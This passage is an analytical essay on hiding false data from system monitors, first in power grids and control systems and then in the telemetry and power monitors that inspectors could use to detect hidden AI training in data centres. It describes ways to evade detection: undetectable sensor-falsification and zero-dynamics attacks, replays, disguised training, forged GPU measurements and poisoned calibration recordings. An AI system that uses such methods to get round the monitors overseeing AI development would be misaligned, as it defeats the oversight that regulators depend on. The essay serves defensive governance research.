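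Four meters are enough because each meter's reading depends on only a few angles. If a bus lies at the end of a single line, its angle affects the power readings at that bus and its neighbour, and the flow readings at the two ends of the line. An attacker who falsifies all four readings can make the bus appear to have any angle. In the largest simulated grid, ten meters were enough in most cases to introduce a chosen error at a chosen bus. These simulations used the linear model, which only approximates a real grid.

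### Which meters to protect

The operator can prevent these attacks by protecting q meters whose readings together determine the state. The attacker must then satisfy q independent equations in q unknowns, and the only solution is c = 0. No attack can then leave the residual unchanged, even if the attacker controls all the other meters. With fewer than q protected meters, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so an attacker who controls the rest can always find a nonzero c that leaves the residual unchanged.

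The choice of meters matters as well as their number. In the three-meter example, protecting any two is enough. But if the operator added a second meter for x₁ and protected only the two x₁ meters, the attacker could still falsify x₂. For the grid with 300 buses, the operator would have to protect 299 meters, a little over a quarter of the total. Protecting a well-chosen set of that size may be expensive, but it is more useful than protecting the same number at random.

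Protecting some meters prevents only the perfectly hidden attacks. If the first two of the three meters are protected, an attacker can still add 3 to the third meter's reading. The monitor misses this 59% of the time, and its estimates of x₁ and x₂ are then each off by 1. The chance of detection rises quickly as the attacker tries to cause a larger error.

### Attackers who know the system only roughly

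The attacker has to know H to calculate Hc. Liu and colleagues note that power companies usually keep H secret, but that an attacker might piece it together from commercial maps of the grid, satellite photographs or careless employees.

If the attacker's version of the table is H′ instead of H, they add H′c to the readings. The Hc part remains invisible, but the difference (H′ − H)c generally doesn't fit the true table and adds to the residual. This difference grows in proportion to c, so a poorly informed attacker can safely introduce only small errors.

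Suppose the attacker in the example controls the first and third meters and wrongly believes that the third reads 1.1 times the difference between x₁ and x₂. To raise x₁ by 10, they add 10 to the first reading and 11 to the third. This creates a mismatch of 1, which raises the probability of an alarm from 5% to about 9%. Raising x₁ by 50 creates a mismatch of 5 and sets off the alarm 82% of the time. Even with a 10% mistake in their knowledge, this attacker can introduce an error ten times as large as they could by changing the first meter alone, with the same risk of an alarm.

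The operator can't rely on keeping H secret. The attacker needs to know only which combinations of readings are consistent, not what each column of H means. An attacker who can record all the readings for long enough could estimate these combinations from how the readings vary, much as a forger of image watermarks looks for secret directions.

### Systems that change over time

A monitor that examines each moment separately also misses any physical attack. If someone opens a valve in a water network, the readings change but remain consistent with each other, because they correctly describe the new state. A dynamic monitor uses a model of how the state evolves, so it can also check whether each set of readings could plausibly follow the last.

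Suppose the temperature of a tank above its surroundings halves every hour, and an attacker controls the only thermometer. If the attacker adds 8 degrees to every reading while the tank cools from 16 to 8 degrees, the thermometer shows 24 and then 16. A dynamic monitor raises an alarm because the reading after 24 should be 12. But if the attacker adds 8 degrees to the first hourly reading, 4 to the second and 2 to the third, the readings are exactly those of a tank that started at 24 degrees.

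Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that this pattern holds for linear systems in general. An attack is undetectable if and only if the readings it produces from one starting state match those the system would have produced, without an attack, from some other starting state. Subtracting one case from the other shows that the attacker needs a disturbance that changes the state but never adds anything to the readings. Engineers call this a zero dynamics attack.

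For a system whose state changes at the rate Ax and whose sensors read Cx, Pasqualetti and colleagues also give the amount of access required. An undetectable attack through k points exists if and only if some number s (which may be complex) and some nonzero vector x give

number of nonzero entries in (sI − A)x + number of nonzero entries in Cx = k

where I is the identity matrix. The first term counts the physical components the attacker has to disturb, and the second counts the sensors they have to falsify. For a monitor without a model of the dynamics, only the second term matters. The first term is zero only if x is one of the system's natural patterns of growth or decay, so an attacker who can reach nothing but sensors has to imitate these patterns, as with the cooling tank.

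A hidden error does little lasting damage if it fades, but in some systems it grows. Suppose a deviation doubles every second unless a controller corrects it. An attacker adds 0.01 to the sensor reading and doubles the added amount every second, so after ten seconds the reading is too high by about 10. The controller has kept the reading near zero, so the true value is about −10. A monitor already running when the attack began could in principle notice the first step, but 0.01 may be far smaller than the sensor's ordinary error.

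Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed undetectable attacks on simulated networks, including one that destabilises a small power grid and one that steals water from a reservoir. They assume the attacker knows the whole system and its state at every moment. Real attackers know less, but a monitor that relies on their ignorance is vulnerable if they learn more, as is a grid operator who relies on keeping H secret.

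Even when an attack causes an alarm, the operator may not be able to tell which sensor is false. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that some attack through k points can be mistaken for a different attack through k or fewer points exactly when some attack through at most 2k points is undetectable. In the three-meter example, two false meters can go undetected, so the operator can't identify even a single false meter. A mismatch of 3 might mean that the first meter reads 3 too high or that either of the others reads 3 too low. Ignoring ordinary errors, adding a fourth meter that reads x₁ + x₂ lets the operator identify a single false meter, because an attacker would then have to falsify three meters to go undetected.

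### Replayed readings

An attacker with no model of the system can still record its sensors during normal operation and play the recording back while doing damage, but must control all the sensors. According to Weerakkody and colleagues, the Stuxnet malware used a replay in part to hide its attacks on centrifuges in Iranian uranium enrichment plants.

The monitor predicts each reading from earlier readings and control signals. When the attacker starts replaying a recording, the readings may jump, but the recorded readings fit one another as well as they did the first time. In many systems, the effect of the monitor's starting estimate gradually fades, so its estimate eventually depends only on the recording, and the alarm goes off no more often than usual. In other systems, the initial discrepancy grows and reveals the replay.

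Replay defeats identity checks in the same way, and the remedy in both cases is to require a response to something new. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a method called physical watermarking, in which the controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. The physical system responds to this signal, so genuine readings contain traces of it, while a recording contains traces of an old signal.

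Suppose the monitor's prediction errors normally have a variance of 1, and the secret signal moves the next reading by a random amount with a variance of 0.1. During a replay, the prediction includes the effect of the new signal but the reading includes the effect of the old one, so the variance of the error rises to 1.2. The monitor also has a record of the new signal, so it can test whether its prediction errors are correlated with that signal. With 200 readings, this check can keep both false alarms and missed replays to about 2%.

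The signal also disturbs the system it protects all the time, even if nobody ever attacks. Engineers often measure control performance by adding up the squared deviations from the target and the squared effort of the controller. An independent random signal raises this sum in proportion to its variance. In the example, halving the variance halves the increase but doubles the number of readings the monitor needs. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014), a paper on the systems that supervise industrial plants, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli therefore look for the signal that gives the highest probability of detection for a given loss of performance. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a system of four water tanks with signals that raised the sum by 10% to 100%.

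### What the secret signal can't expose

The secret signal exposes attackers who replace the readings but not those who only add to them. In a linear system, the readings are the sum of the response to the secret signal and the response to the attack. A replay replaces the genuine readings with recorded ones, which removes the response to the current signal. The attacks of Liu and colleagues and the zero dynamics attacks leave this response in place, so the monitor finds it as usual. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that the secret signal does not change whether an undetectable attack exists, and that the attacker can design one without knowing the signal.

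To stop attackers who know the system, the operator has to change it in a way they can't know. Weerakkody and colleagues add extra components with their own sensors. The rules for how these components respond to the original system change randomly at every step, and a number known only to the operator determines the changes. The extra readings work like the tag on an authenticated message, because an attacker who falsifies the ordinary readings also has to produce extra readings that match.

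In tests on the simulated tanks, an attacker who knew every change could alter the water levels substantially and remain completely undetected. The monitor easily caught an attacker who knew only the probabilities of the changes, even when the alterations were small. This defence applies the earlier argument about H′ by changing H before the attacker can learn it. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) also uses auxiliary systems, but has them send data only at certain moments to reduce communication.

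### Telling AI training from other work

Some proposals for regulating AI require an inspector to know what a data centre's chips (mostly GPUs) are doing. A rule might permit a company to run finished models (inference) but forbid it to train new ones above a certain size. Here the genuine source is permitted work, and a spoof is a set of measurements that makes forbidden training look permitted.

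In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier can recognise training from nine measurements that Nvidia's GPUs already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took each measurement once per second in 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. The measurements don't reveal the model or its data, which makes them easier for companies to accept.

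The researchers then acted as both evader and defender for five rounds. In each round, they invented new disguises and retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, the evader could examine the previous round's classifier. The results depended heavily on what each side knew.

| What the two sides knew | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on other runs of the same kinds of work and disguise | 98.2% accuracy |
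| Classifier had not seen this kind of disguise | 95.2% accuracy on average |
| Classifier had not seen this kind of disguise, and the evader knew an earlier version | 43–87% detected |
| Evader knew this very version | 6–100% detected |

The ranges in the third and last rows aren't directly comparable, because the third row gives averages for two groups of disguises, while the last appears to give the extremes for single disguises. After the researchers also trained the classifier on the disguises in the last row, it detected all of them. But a real inspector can train a classifier on a disguise only after finding out about it.

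The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted work. If this rate applied to every 30-second window, a GPU that never trained anything would cause nearly 90 false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to wait for several flags in a row before acting.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that defenders have a lasting advantage because training takes about three times as much computation per word as inference, and therefore more energy. An evader can spread this energy out but can't avoid using it. This makes training harder to hide, but it doesn't mean that any one set of measurements must look suspicious, because the monitor measures energy and not the number of words processed.

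### Measurements the operator could forge

All these figures assume that the measurements are true. That is reasonable if the evader rents GPUs from a cloud company, because the company reads the measurements itself. Seferis and Fist (2026) rely on this case in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They want to catch developers who split a large training run between several cloud companies, and each company first has to recognise training on its own machines.

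If the evader owns the data centre, the evader's software reads the measurements, so the evader controls what every sensor reports. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the evader could invent the values or replay those of an authorised job. No improvement to the classifier can expose such a replay.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three guarantees the hardware must provide. The operator must be unable to tamper with the measurements where the chip produces them. The chip must sign them and include a fresh random number from the inspector, so that old values don't pass as new ones. And the inspector needs proof that the monitoring software is the agreed version. Current GPUs lack these protections for their measurements. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) instead looks for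 signs of activity in the timing and memory behaviour of computations. These signs remain observable when neither the GPU nor its host computer is trustworthy, but the paper offers them as a complement to other safeguards.

An inspector can also bring their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single GPU and recorded the current ten million times per second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy for AI models it had not seen. It detected the hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time when it had not been trained on that disguise, and at least 98% of the time with an added rule for detecting a particular trace that training leaves.

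Protecting one sensor doesn't secure all the others, as the grid example shows. Rahman and Tajdari compared one GPU's reported power with the reading of a meter at the wall socket and found that the two rose and fell together during ordinary work. An operator who forged the GPU's power reading would therefore risk contradicting the meter. But the meter gives little information about memory use or clock speed, so the operator could still falsify those as long as the false values were consistent with the total power.

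*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a similar probe but checks whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. The inspector records examples of that work, and the monitor flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of training or of ways to disguise it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained disguised training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

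The recording is the weak point because the inspector has to make it on the operator's hardware. The monitor sets its threshold so that 5% of the windows in part of this recording lie above it. If training makes up about 5% of that part, the threshold rises until some training passes. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 genuine ones cut detection of one disguise from 100% to zero, with no extra false alarms. This is a practical case of the corrupted training samples Barni and Tondi studied. The inspector needs to control the conditions of the recording as strictly as the probe. Kimpson didn't test operators who adapt their disguises to the monitor.

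### A monitor that the other side can inspect

Rahman and Tajdari treat an evader's knowledge of the classifier as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the classifier. This may be a fair description for a company under national law, but not for an agreement between rival states, because neither state has reason to install a monitor it can't examine. A secret classifier might collect military or commercial information, or its owner might adjust it to produce false accusations. A state that examines the classifier before accepting it can also test disguises against its own copy for as long as it likes.

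Negotiators should therefore judge a monitor by its performance against white-box attackers, shown in the last row of the table above, rather than by the 98.2%. Even the 43–87% is too favourable, because those evaders had studied an older version of the classifier. The inspector could keep retraining it, but under such an agreement the other side would see every new version too.

The remaining option is to make hiding difficult, even for an operator who knows how the monitor works. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimated how difficult it would be to hide training from a power meter that covers a whole data centre. In their simulations, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the monitor still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small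 experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. That much extra computation would deter most companies, but a government that considers the model vital might accept it.

Even if the operator knows the classifier, the inspector can also keep secret which GPUs it will examine and when, choosing both at random for each inspection, just as a signature scheme can be public while its key stays secret. Random selection helps against an operator who trains only part of the time or on some of the GPUs. If ten inspections each had an independent 43% chance of catching the operator, all ten would fail only 0.4% of the time. But random timing doesn't help against a disguise that passes the known classifier whenever the inspector looks.
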